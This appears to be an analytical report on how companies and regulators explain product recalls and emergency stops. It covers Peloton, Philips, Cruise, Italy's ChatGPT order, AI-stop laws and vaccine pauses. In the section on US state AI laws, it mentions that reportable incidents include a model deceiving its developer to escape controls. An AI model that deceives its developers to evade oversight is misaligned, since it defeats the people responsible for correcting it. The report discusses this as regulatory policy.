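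In March 2021 a child died in an accident with Peloton's Tread+ treadmill. The company's chief executive, John Foley, wrote to owners on 18 March reminding them to keep children and pets away from the machine. On 17 April the CPSC used its exception and told households with small children or pets to stop using it immediately. The agency gave unusually full reasons, including why a milder remedy was not enough. It knew of 39 incidents and believed that at least one had occurred while a parent was running, so locking the machine away between uses would not remove the hazard.

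Peloton (2021) called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and insisted that owners who followed the instructions had no reason to stop using the treadmill. Its best argument was about the agency's video, which showed an accident that removing the safety key would have prevented. It had no equally good answer about the running parent, because the key has to be in place while somebody runs. Section 6(b) also requires the CPSC to include a firm's comments, so a summary of this rebuttal appeared in the warning. An owner could therefore read in one document that she should stop using the treadmill at once and that it was safe.

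Product Safety Letter's *Timing and Control of Safety Notices* (2021) observed that the quarrel was partly about who controlled the timing. The *Washington Post* had reported the disagreement hours before the warning, citing an unnamed official. Wahba's *Peloton shares tank as feud with consumer agency over treadmills heats up* (2021) reported that Peloton's shares fell 10 per cent on the next trading day.

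After 18 days, on 5 May, Peloton agreed to recall the Tread+ and a second model, and Foley apologised in CPSC (2021) for the company's "mistake in our initial response". Consumer Reports (2021) argued that the delay showed a need to overhaul product safety law. CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023) later disclosed that Peloton had begun receiving reports of people and objects pulled under the machine in December 2018, and had more than 150 by the time it reported the defect. The public did not have this information in April 2021, when it was weighing Peloton's word against the regulator's. The settlement also resolved charges that Peloton had knowingly delivered 38 of the treadmills after the recall.

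A firm is entitled to contest a regulator's reasons, and sometimes it will be right. But Peloton based its case on the instructions in its manual while holding accident reports that the public could not see. If it had published the number of reports, owners could have judged whether ordinary families were managing to follow the instructions.

### A reason that never arrives

Philips Respironics recalled millions of breathing machines, most of them for sleep apnoea, in June 2021 because the foam that deadened their noise could break down and users might inhale particles or chemicals from it. The company had publicly named the specific hazard, yet many patients had not heard about it or didn't know what to do. Drugwatch (2022) reported an FDA estimate that only about half of the users had registered for a replacement after nine months.

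On 10 March 2022 the FDA ruled that Philips's efforts to notify people of the recall had been inadequate. It ordered the company to inform every user, supplier, distributor, retailer and health care provider of the recall and the health risks of the foam. A lawyer who advises on such matters told MedTech Dive that such orders are "fairly rare" because the agency usually settles its concerns in discussion.

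Comparing Philips's 50 per cent with Samsung's 97 is unfair to Philips. Mobile networks know who their customers are and can send a message to the faulty phone itself, whereas breathing machines reach patients through equipment suppliers. Patients also had a harder choice, because replacements were scarce and giving up the machine could be dangerous for some of them. That was a reason for Philips to tell them more.

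### What Cruise's regulators did not see

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise met officials the next day and played them a video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shared the full video promptly. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself". Poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, although many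 employees already knew about it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Auto Dealer Today's *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits* (2023) lists the department's two grounds: the vehicles were not safe for public use, and the company had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that the second ground concerned the details of the collision. Separating the grounds was useful because a company could repair the software and still not have answered the charge of misleading the regulator. The conditions for lifting the suspension were much less clear. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date, and the department gave Cruise the steps for reinstatement without publishing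 them.

In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. The recall papers estimated that, without the change, a similar collision could cause serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By that estimate the fault was rare, and Cruise could fix it remotely, but the damage from the concealment was harder to repair. The chief executive resigned that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay California's utilities regulator $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing the time and money it would need and the growing competition, so the accident was not the only cause.

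### Recalls that remove nothing

A software recall often takes no vehicles off the road. In May 2025 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, recalled 1,212 vehicles because they could hit gates and chains. It had finished updating their software the previous November, so the recall only put the fault and the repair on the public record.

Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses whose lights were flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 cases. Waymo had already updated the software in some 3,000 vehicles by mid-November, but the district reported further violations after that and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Like Samsung with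 its replacement phones, Waymo had clearly stated the fault and named its remedy, but the school district could see from its own bus cameras that the remedy had not stopped the violations. When a company can't show that a repair works, it should announce it as an attempt and publish the result.

### Who complies, and what investors punish

In 2017 CPSC staff calculated that consumers returned or repaired only about 6 per cent of the recalled products that had reached them, but about half when firms contacted buyers directly. Rupp and Taylor found in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?* (2002) that owners of recalled cars were more likely to have them repaired when the defect was serious and the car was new. Both findings are correlations. For example, firms tend to have the addresses of people who buy expensive goods, and those people would take more trouble over a recall anyway. Still,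 the findings suggest that it helps to tell owners plainly how dangerous a defect is, and that few owners see an explanation posted on a website.

Investors, by contrast, appear to react worse to proactive recalls. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, examined CPSC recalls from 1996 to 2007 using an event study, which measures how far a company's share price moves around an announcement compared with what the wider market would predict. Firms that responded proactively to complaints lost more value than passive firms, whatever the type of company or product. The paper suggests that investors take a prompt recall as a sign that the problem is serious, since otherwise the firm would have waited.

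This result is awkward for anyone who advises openness because it benefits the firm, but it has limits. Firms may move fastest when they privately know that a defect is serious, in which case investors are reacting correctly to the defect rather than punishing the speed. An event study also covers only a few days, and Coombs reported that the share prices of firms that communicate actively fall further at first and then recover better. Nor is a proactive recall necessarily well explained, since a firm can recall a product early and say almost nothing about why.

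Other studies point the opposite way, including *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017), which found that share prices suffered when companies delayed car recalls in the United States. Regulators often investigate car defects in public, so investors may already expect a recall and worry more about what a delay conceals. With household goods, investors may first hear of the problem when the recall is announced.

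The penalties in these cases add little to the financial case for prompt, open disclosure. Oregon's settlement over Motrin was trivial for Johnson & Johnson, and Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million. Peloton's $19 million penalty was more substantial, but the Tylenol recall cost Johnson & Johnson about $100 million before tax, though nobody had accused it of wrongdoing in that case. A manager who cares only about next month's share price can rationally prefer to wait or keep quiet and hope that nobody alerts regulators.

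So the main reason to explain a recall promptly is that people who have the product at home cannot protect themselves from a hazard they don't know about. If investors assume the worst when they see a prompt recall, a firm can still try to limit its losses by publishing the number of units, the injuries so far and the expected cost, so that investors have less to guess. Chen and colleagues did not test whether firms that did this lost less.

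## What reasons does the law require of an emergency order?

A government that stops something by binding order has less freedom over what it says than a firm that recalls a product voluntarily, because a court may later ask what justified the order. In the United States and Europe, officials facing an emergency can usually act without notice or a hearing if they give reasons and a hearing soon afterwards. In 1908, for example, the US Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy food its inspectors thought was putrid without first hearing from the owner, who could sue later if the food had been good.

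### How soon officials must explain

The FDA can stop a drug trial by phone. Before imposing this "clinical hold", its staff normally try to settle the problem with the sponsor, the company or researcher responsible for the trial, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the agency must explain the hold in writing as soon as possible, and within 30 days. The regulation, 21 CFR 312.42, lists the permitted grounds, such as an unreasonable and significant risk of injury. Once the sponsor has answered every point in the letter, the FDA must reply within 30 days.

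FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the 1987 commentary on the rule, records several objections to this procedure. One commenter wanted the agency to impose a hold only after the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, unless patients' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA replied that its reviewers have little time, since a trial may begin 30 days after the agency hears of it and may then change substantially without advance notice.

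The patients have less protection than the sponsor. According to the US National Institutes of Health guide *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), those already in a trial usually have to stop the treatment, although the FDA sometimes lets them continue. The FDA sends its explanation to the sponsor, and its rules generally forbid it even to acknowledge a trial that the sponsor has not made public. Patients therefore depend on the sponsor to tell them why their treatment ended.

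When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends or revokes a pilot's or airline's certificate by emergency order, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there really was an emergency. The board must rule on that within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. It makes sense to judge urgency separately, because a serious breach may have gone on for months without becoming more dangerous.

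The FAA's groundings of entire fleets are good models of how to set a condition for lifting an emergency order. In January 2013, after two battery incidents, it barred Boeing 787s from flying until operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. In November 2020, it let the 737 MAX fly again after specifying the corrective actions that every aircraft needed first. In both cases, the FAA wanted proof that the risk was gone. As Perez points out, neither order set a date for the fleet's return or made it wait for the accident investigation to end.

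### The "good cause" exception

An American agency making a rule that binds a whole industry must normally publish a proposal, consider comments, and wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets it skip these steps for "good cause", when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must publish its finding of good cause with a brief statement of its reasons. The FAA routinely uses this exception for urgent airworthiness directives, including the one on the 787's battery.

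Courts read the exception narrowly because any agency in a hurry would want to use it. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down rules on subsidised telephone captioning because the Federal Communications Commission had not produced enough evidence for its prediction that the subsidy fund would run out of money.

The Act has few rules about explaining an order against a single company. Its general duty to give "a brief statement of the grounds" applies when an agency refuses a request, such as a licence application. Before suspending a licence, an agency must ordinarily give written notice of the facts and a chance to correct the problem, unless public safety requires otherwise. Much of the pressure to explain an emergency order therefore comes from the possibility of court review. But Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Act, including its provisions on judicial review.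 The government used these controls to suspend two AI models in June 2026.

### Why courts ignore reasons invented later

The rule that a court judges an agency on the reasons it gave at the time comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the SEC was considering their plans to reorganise it. The SEC refused to let those shares convert on the same terms as other preferred shares, citing court doctrine on managers' duties that it considered settled. The Supreme Court found that the doctrine did not justify the refusal. The SEC's lawyers argued that the agency's own experience also supported the decision, but the Court would not consider that argument because the SEC had not relied on it when making the decision.

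Congress gives such decisions to the agency, so a judge who supplied a better reason would be making the decision in the agency's place. The rule also enforces John Gardner's condition that someone who justifies an action must have acted on the reasons offered. In 2020 the Supreme Court applied the rule to the government's attempt to end a programme protecting people who had come to the United States illegally as children. The Court refused to consider new reasons that a cabinet secretary wrote nine months after the decision.

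Critics can fairly ask how much this achieves, since an agency that loses may reach the same result again with better reasons. The SEC did so, and the Supreme Court upheld its second decision in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, quoted a line he attributed to Mark Twain: "The more you explain it, the more I don't understand it."

Something similar happened after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. The US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling and cited a report implying that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, which several of them publicly denied. A federal judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt,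 but an appeals court reversed him in 2013 because his injunction covered only the first order. By then, Perez notes, rigs had left the Gulf of Mexico and deepwater permits had fallen sharply, so the drilling companies gained very little from winning the argument about reasons.

### When a later hearing is enough

The leading American case on hearings before emergency orders is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). A 1977 law told federal inspectors to stop surface coal mining immediately if it endangered the public or was likely to cause significant, imminent environmental harm. Mining companies argued that stopping work without a prior hearing violated their constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court disagreed because protecting the public from imminent danger justified acting at once, the standards were specific enough to limit the inspectors'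 discretion, and the companies could get a prompt review.

In that review, a company could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and an order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing at or near the mine. The inspector had to describe the violation, the remedy and the part of the mine the order covered, and the stop lasted until the violation ended. The law therefore required most of a full explanation, including the condition for lifting the order.

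Under *Hodel*, the government may postpone a hearing but must still hold one. An appeals court applied a related principle even in a national-security case, *Ralls* (2014), requiring the government to show a company the unclassified evidence against it. A later hearing doesn't undo a company's losses from a mistaken stop, and the government often doesn't have to repay them.

### The European duty to state reasons

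Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. The EU's Court of Justice reads this to mean that the reasoning must be clear enough for the people affected to understand the decision and for a court to review it, though it need not cover every fact. An institution must normally give its reasons along with the decision, and if it gave none, it cannot supply them for the first time in court. This rule resembles *Chenery*, but the treaty itself imposes the duty to give reasons, and the EU's charter of rights repeats it.

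In *Kadi* (2008), the European Court of Justice accepted that the EU need not warn people before freezing their assets, since they could move the money, but required it to tell them the grounds as soon as possible afterwards. OpenAI's directors had a similar reason for secrecy before they dismissed Sam Altman, but it no longer applied once they had dismissed him.

Article 296 does not bind national authorities, but a 1990 Italian law requires Italy's authorities to give the facts and legal grounds for their decisions.

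### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows national authorities to restrict or ban the use of personal data. ChatGPT cannot work without processing what its users type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

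Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), an English translation of the order, contains four findings. OpenAI gave no privacy information to users or to other people whose data it had collected. It had no proper legal basis for collecting data to train its models. ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes wrong. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13. The authority listed the GDPR articles it thought OpenAI had broken, gave the company 20 days to respond, and explained how to appeal to a court.

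The authority's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone under a rule for cases too urgent to convene the full board. The order would have lapsed if the board had not ratified it within 30 days, and the board ratified it on 8 April.

But Stanzione did not explain why the matter was so urgent. The lawyer Carlo Blengino objected to this on 2 April, in a mailing-list message that Benedetto (2023) quotes in reply, and said that it invited controversy. His objection was a good one, because ChatGPT had been public for four months and had lacked a legal basis from the start. The danger to children was a better reason for haste, but it had also existed since the launch.

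The most likely explanation for the timing is a data breach on 20 March, when ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. The authority cited the breach in its public statement of 31 March, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported, but did not include it in the order's findings. In a later decision in the case, Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority wrote that its investigation had begun with press reports of the breach. Newspaper readers therefore had an explanation for the timing that a judge would not have found in the order.

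The order also contained no conditions for lifting it. OpenAI's managers met the board by video on 5 April and asked it to revoke the order. On 11 April, 12 days after the order, the board published nine conditions, which Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out in Italian and English. The table groups them by the finding each one addresses.

| Finding in March | What OpenAI had to do | Deadline |
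|---|---|---|
| No privacy information | Publish a notice, and show it to users when they register or next log in | 30 April |
| No legal basis for training | Stop citing its contract with users and rely on consent or "legitimate interest"; let users and others object | 30 April |
| Inaccurate statements about people | Let people have errors corrected or, if that is impossible, their data erased | 30 April |
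| No age check | Ask all users in Italy their age | 30 April |
| No age check | Submit a plan for verifying ages, and start carrying it out | 31 May; 30 September |
| None | Run an information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May |

The board promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the conditions due by 30 April. OpenAI and any Italian user who read the conditions could therefore see exactly what would end the ban. Service returned on 28 April, four weeks after it stopped, and ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported the authority's explanation the same day.

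One could also conclude from the nine conditions that the authority had found real legal faults and used its emergency power to get them fixed quickly. Asking children to type in their age was a weak remedy if they were in urgent danger, because a ten-year-old can type 18, and the board evidently thought that proper verification could wait until the autumn. None of the conditions concerned the security of the leaked data, even though the leak had started the case.

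Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with concrete changes to the product within weeks, and argues that OpenAI would not have made them voluntarily. In November 2024 the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to report the breach and for not running the campaign as ordered, but a court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland's data protection authority, which had become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024 after the company set up a subsidiary there. The judge never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains, so the judgment neither confirmed nor rejected the four findings of March 2023.

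### Who can stop an AI model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on which other companies build products. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

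The article is loosely worded on when the Commission may do this. The Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern". A recall is a much harsher measure, but it only has to meet the general requirement that measures be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, but doesn't have to.

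Providers have a right to reasons. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a passage of the Act that gives them the same procedural rights as manufacturers under EU product law. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before taking it. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. These rights belong to the provider, so a hospital or software firm that depends on the model would learn the grounds only if the Commission or the provider published them.

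The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the recall power appears to have survived intact. Perez, writing in October, still describes both the power and its fines. The amendments gave the AI Office new investigatory powers and extended its authority to AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they also postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The postponed duties include one of Europe's few duties to stop a system, which requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system they have reason to think is dangerous.

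American states have concentrated on reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Under both laws, an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Perez points out that neither law lets officials interrupt the model. The reporting duty also does not require a developer to tell its users why it has withdrawn a model, and a developer that pauses a model as a precaution, when no incident has occurred, does not have to report anything.

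Perez's survey covers forty instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Seven have binding requirements to stop: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or end a licence. California's act requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the marks that identify AI-made content, a rule that has little to do with danger.

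Vietnam's law assigns responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can order a suspension themselves. Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies would work in a real emergency. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that Congress has not passed, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident of a kind defined in the bill.

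None of the forty laws fully specifies when a stopped system may resume, so under most of them a company told to suspend its model could not look up what it had to prove, as the owner of a grounded 787 could. Perez also finds that many of the laws let the regulated company judge whether it has reached the point where it must stop. That could protect a company from hasty officials, but it also means nobody outside the company has to state a reason.

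The survey leaves out laws that were not written for AI, so it understates what governments can do. Governments can use data protection law or export controls to stop a model quickly, but the standards in those laws concern privacy or foreign access. Officials worried about some other danger may therefore have to justify the stop on grounds that are not their main concern. The reasons they publish may then be legally sufficient but leave users wondering what the officials were worried about.

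## Does the public keep trusting a regulator that stops a product and says why?

A court ruling on whether an agency's reasons satisfied the law doesn't show whether the public believed them. The suspensions of two COVID-19 vaccines in spring 2021 provide unusually good evidence about public belief, because researchers were already surveying people about vaccination when the suspensions began. They asked whether people would take the suspended vaccine, whether they would take any COVID-19 vaccine, and whether they trusted the authorities, and the answers to these questions often changed in different directions.

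### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FDA recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. After about 6.8 million doses, six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare type of blood clot, and one had died. The agencies said they were acting "out of an abundance of caution", according to Brookings' *Tracking the impact of the J&J pause across social media*. Samsung had used the same phrase, but the agencies published the number of cases alongside it.

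They also explained why a warning alone would not be enough. Heparin, the usual drug for clots, could make this type worse, so doctors needed time to learn how to recognise and treat it. Officials took questions that morning and said they expected the pause to last a matter of days. An expert committee then examined the evidence in public meetings. The agencies found 15 cases in all, and after ten days they lifted the pause and added a warning about the clots. Their explanation was nearly complete, though they had not said beforehand how many cases would trigger a pause.

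Confidence in the vaccine fell immediately. In an Economist/YouGov poll reported by The Washington Times (2021), the share of American adults who thought it was safe dropped from 52 to 37 per cent. SurveyMonkey's *Poll* found that among unvaccinated people who were unsure about vaccination, the share willing to take it fell from 33 to 17 per cent within a week.

Willingness to be vaccinated at all held up much better. *KFF COVID-19 Vaccine Monitor* (Hamel, Lopes et al., 2021) found that 64 per cent of adults had received a dose or wanted one as soon as possible, up from 61 per cent in March. Only 46 per cent were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, against 69 per cent for each of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Avoiding one vaccine while accepting the others was a reasonable response to what the agencies had said.

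It is harder to tell whether the pause put off people who were still undecided. In April 2021 the keenest people were getting vaccinated every day, so the unvaccinated group grew more reluctant even if nobody changed their mind. The best check is to interview the same people twice. Researchers did this with 1,143 unvaccinated people, according to Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021), and found that attitudes were stable, with a slight shift towards vaccination. Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, used a regular Census Bureau survey and found no change in the trend of hesitancy. People who were already hesitant did become more worried about safety.

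### Trust in the people who called the pause

In *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) gave 34,284 American adults a short description of the pause and asked separately how it affected their trust in the system that monitors vaccine safety. About 34 per cent said it increased their trust and 40 per cent said it made no difference, which leaves roughly a quarter whose trust fell. The answers depended heavily on whether people already trusted the CDC.

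| Response to information about the pause | Trusted the CDC | Did not trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in safety monitoring | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Less trust in safety monitoring | 13.3% | 51.6% |
| Less willing to take a different COVID-19 vaccine | 22.4% | 63.8% |

The same explanation therefore reassured many people who trusted the agency and alarmed many who did not. These figures probably exaggerate both reactions, since people tend to overstate how much news has changed their minds, and only about 5 per cent of those who saw the invitation took part. Averages can also hide losses in particular groups. Hamel and colleagues found that 18 per cent of unvaccinated Hispanic women were less likely to want any COVID-19 vaccine after hearing about the clots, compared with 7 per cent of unvaccinated adults overall.

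The CDC's wording was also needlessly vague. Its web page on the pause mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, showed the CDC's information to two groups of unvaccinated adults, 557 people in all, and asked them to guess how many reports there were. In the group chosen for its neutral or negative views of the vaccines, 69 per cent guessed 100 or more, compared with 47 per cent of the other group. The participants were volunteers, not a representative sample, but the CDC could have prevented the error by saying there were six.

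The warning issued when the pause ended did not reach everyone, either. In a follow-up survey by Salmon and colleagues, 17.5 per cent of the 1,845 people who said they had received the vaccine after the pause reported that nobody had told them about the clots.

### Europe's uneven suspensions

European governments made different decisions about the AstraZeneca vaccine on much the same evidence. Austria withdrew one batch on 7 March 2021, and Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the vaccine entirely on 11 March. By 15 March, 18 countries had suspended it, while the UK never did. The European Medicines Agency said on 18 March that the benefits outweighed the risks, and 15 governments resumed using the vaccine within hours.

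*Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance* (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) reports a survey in eight countries. Its March round happened to begin on 10 March. Acceptance, measured as whether people would follow official advice to take an approved COVID-19 vaccine, fell by 8 percentage points after that day. It fell by 11 points in the five countries that suspended the vaccine that month, and hardly changed in Hungary, the UK and the United States, which did not. Part of the fall came before people's own governments had acted, so a suspension in Denmark could lower acceptance in Italy. The baseline is only one day of interviews, though, with roughly 70 people in each country. Acceptance had partly recovered by April.

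*Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021) reports a contrary result from a panel of 1,491 Danes, of whom 89 per cent were willing to be vaccinated in both February and late March. Petersen and his co-authors object that acceptance had been rising until 10 March, so a February baseline could hide a fall. They also suggest that a yes-or-no question misses people who became less sure without changing their answer. If so, both results could be right.

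*The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,628 survey responses from just before and just after the suspension of AstraZeneca's vaccine in the Netherlands. Intentions to get vaccinated did not change significantly, but trust in the government's campaign fell by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. People were much less willing to take AstraZeneca's vaccine than COVID-19 vaccines in general.

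Whether people got vaccinated matters more than what they told pollsters. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared vaccination rates in 19 countries that paused the vaccine and then resumed it with rates in 9 that never paused. First-dose uptake of any COVID-19 vaccine was about half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is reassuring, but many Europeans were still waiting for a dose that spring, so a modest drop in willingness might not have shown up in vaccination rates. The study also left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine.

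A credible announcement that the danger has passed may also help. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, found that willingness to be vaccinated in and around Luxembourg was falling sharply before the EMA's statement and rose by almost 50 points afterwards. The estimate rests on as few as 128 people close to the cut-off, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 20 to 80 points. Governments reinstated the vaccine the same evening, so nobody can separate the effect of the agency's reasons from that of the decision to resume.

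Denmark dropped the AstraZeneca vaccine altogether, and its announcement is a good example of how to explain a decision that differs from other countries'. The Danish Health Authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* gave three reasons: a possible link to very rare clots, an epidemic under control, and the availability of other vaccines. Someone in a country with more infections and fewer alternatives could accept these reasons and still want the vaccine.

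A suspension in Australia ended less well. In 2010 the country stopped giving flu vaccine to children under five after reports of fever-induced convulsions, which investigators later traced to one brand. Vaccination resumed with the other brands. According to The BMJ's *Restoring confidence after the covid-19 Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine pause* (2021), the childhood flu vaccination rate in Western Australia fell from 45.5 per cent in 2009 to 7.9 per cent in 2010, and was only 17.3 per cent in 2011. The suspension explains some of the fall in 2010, but not the low rate a year later. Parents are often more cautious for their children than for themselves, and flu did not frighten people in 2011 as COVID-19 did in 2021.

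### What openness costs

Observing how the public reacts to a real suspension cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the bad news. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, 2021) therefore ran experiments with more than 13,000 people, about half Danish and half American. Some participants read vague statements about a vaccine, while others read open statements that disclosed either its good features or its drawbacks.

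Open statements about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Michael Bang Petersen, the political scientist who led the research, argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that hesitation caused by openness is based on reasons, so officials can still discuss it. That is harder with people who suspect a cover-up.

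The experiments measured trust soon after people had read a statement, so the claim that openness preserves trust until the next crisis is an inference. The trade-off appeared only when the statement was open about something unwelcome. Openness about a vaccine's good points increased support for it, and agencies don't need to be persuaded to share those.

Supporting evidence comes from people who already distrusted COVID-19 vaccines. In a British trial summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers rewrote a persuasive message about the vaccines to give the benefits, risks and uncertainties. Readers overall trusted the new version no less than the original, and those with neutral or negative views trusted it slightly more. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of 763 vaccine-hesitant people, found that almost 35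 per cent thought statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, 61 per cent felt key information was missing, but 91 per cent blamed communication they could not understand. More information would not have been enough for them unless it was also clearer.

### How to admit uncertainty

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the pooled effects of mentioning uncertainty, compared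 with not mentioning it, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Effect on | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range therefore barely reduced trust in the source, while vague words reduced it slightly. The researchers also changed a live BBC News article about unemployment, and among 1,531 readers the range again had no effect on trust in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023).

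These studies used official statistics, which rarely alarm people. Stedtnitz and colleagues tested something closer to an emergency in an experiment with 2,165 people in December 2020. Some participants saw estimates of an invented vaccine's safety and effectiveness with a range, and others saw them without one. Seeing the range did not make people less willing to take the vaccine. When later results were worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine. An agency that grounds an aircraft could apply this by estimating that the investigation will take three to eight weeks, rather than promising a month.

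Admitting uncertainty helps only when the uncertainty is real, because a regulator can mislead people by overstating doubt as well as by hiding it. In 2025 the CDC replaced its statement of the scientific consensus on vaccines and autism with one that emphasised uncertainty, although research has found no link between them. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports that when researchers showed nearly 3,000 Americans different versions of the information, even subtle changes in wording significantly affected how people saw both vaccines and the authorities.

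### The regulator that explained why it was not acting

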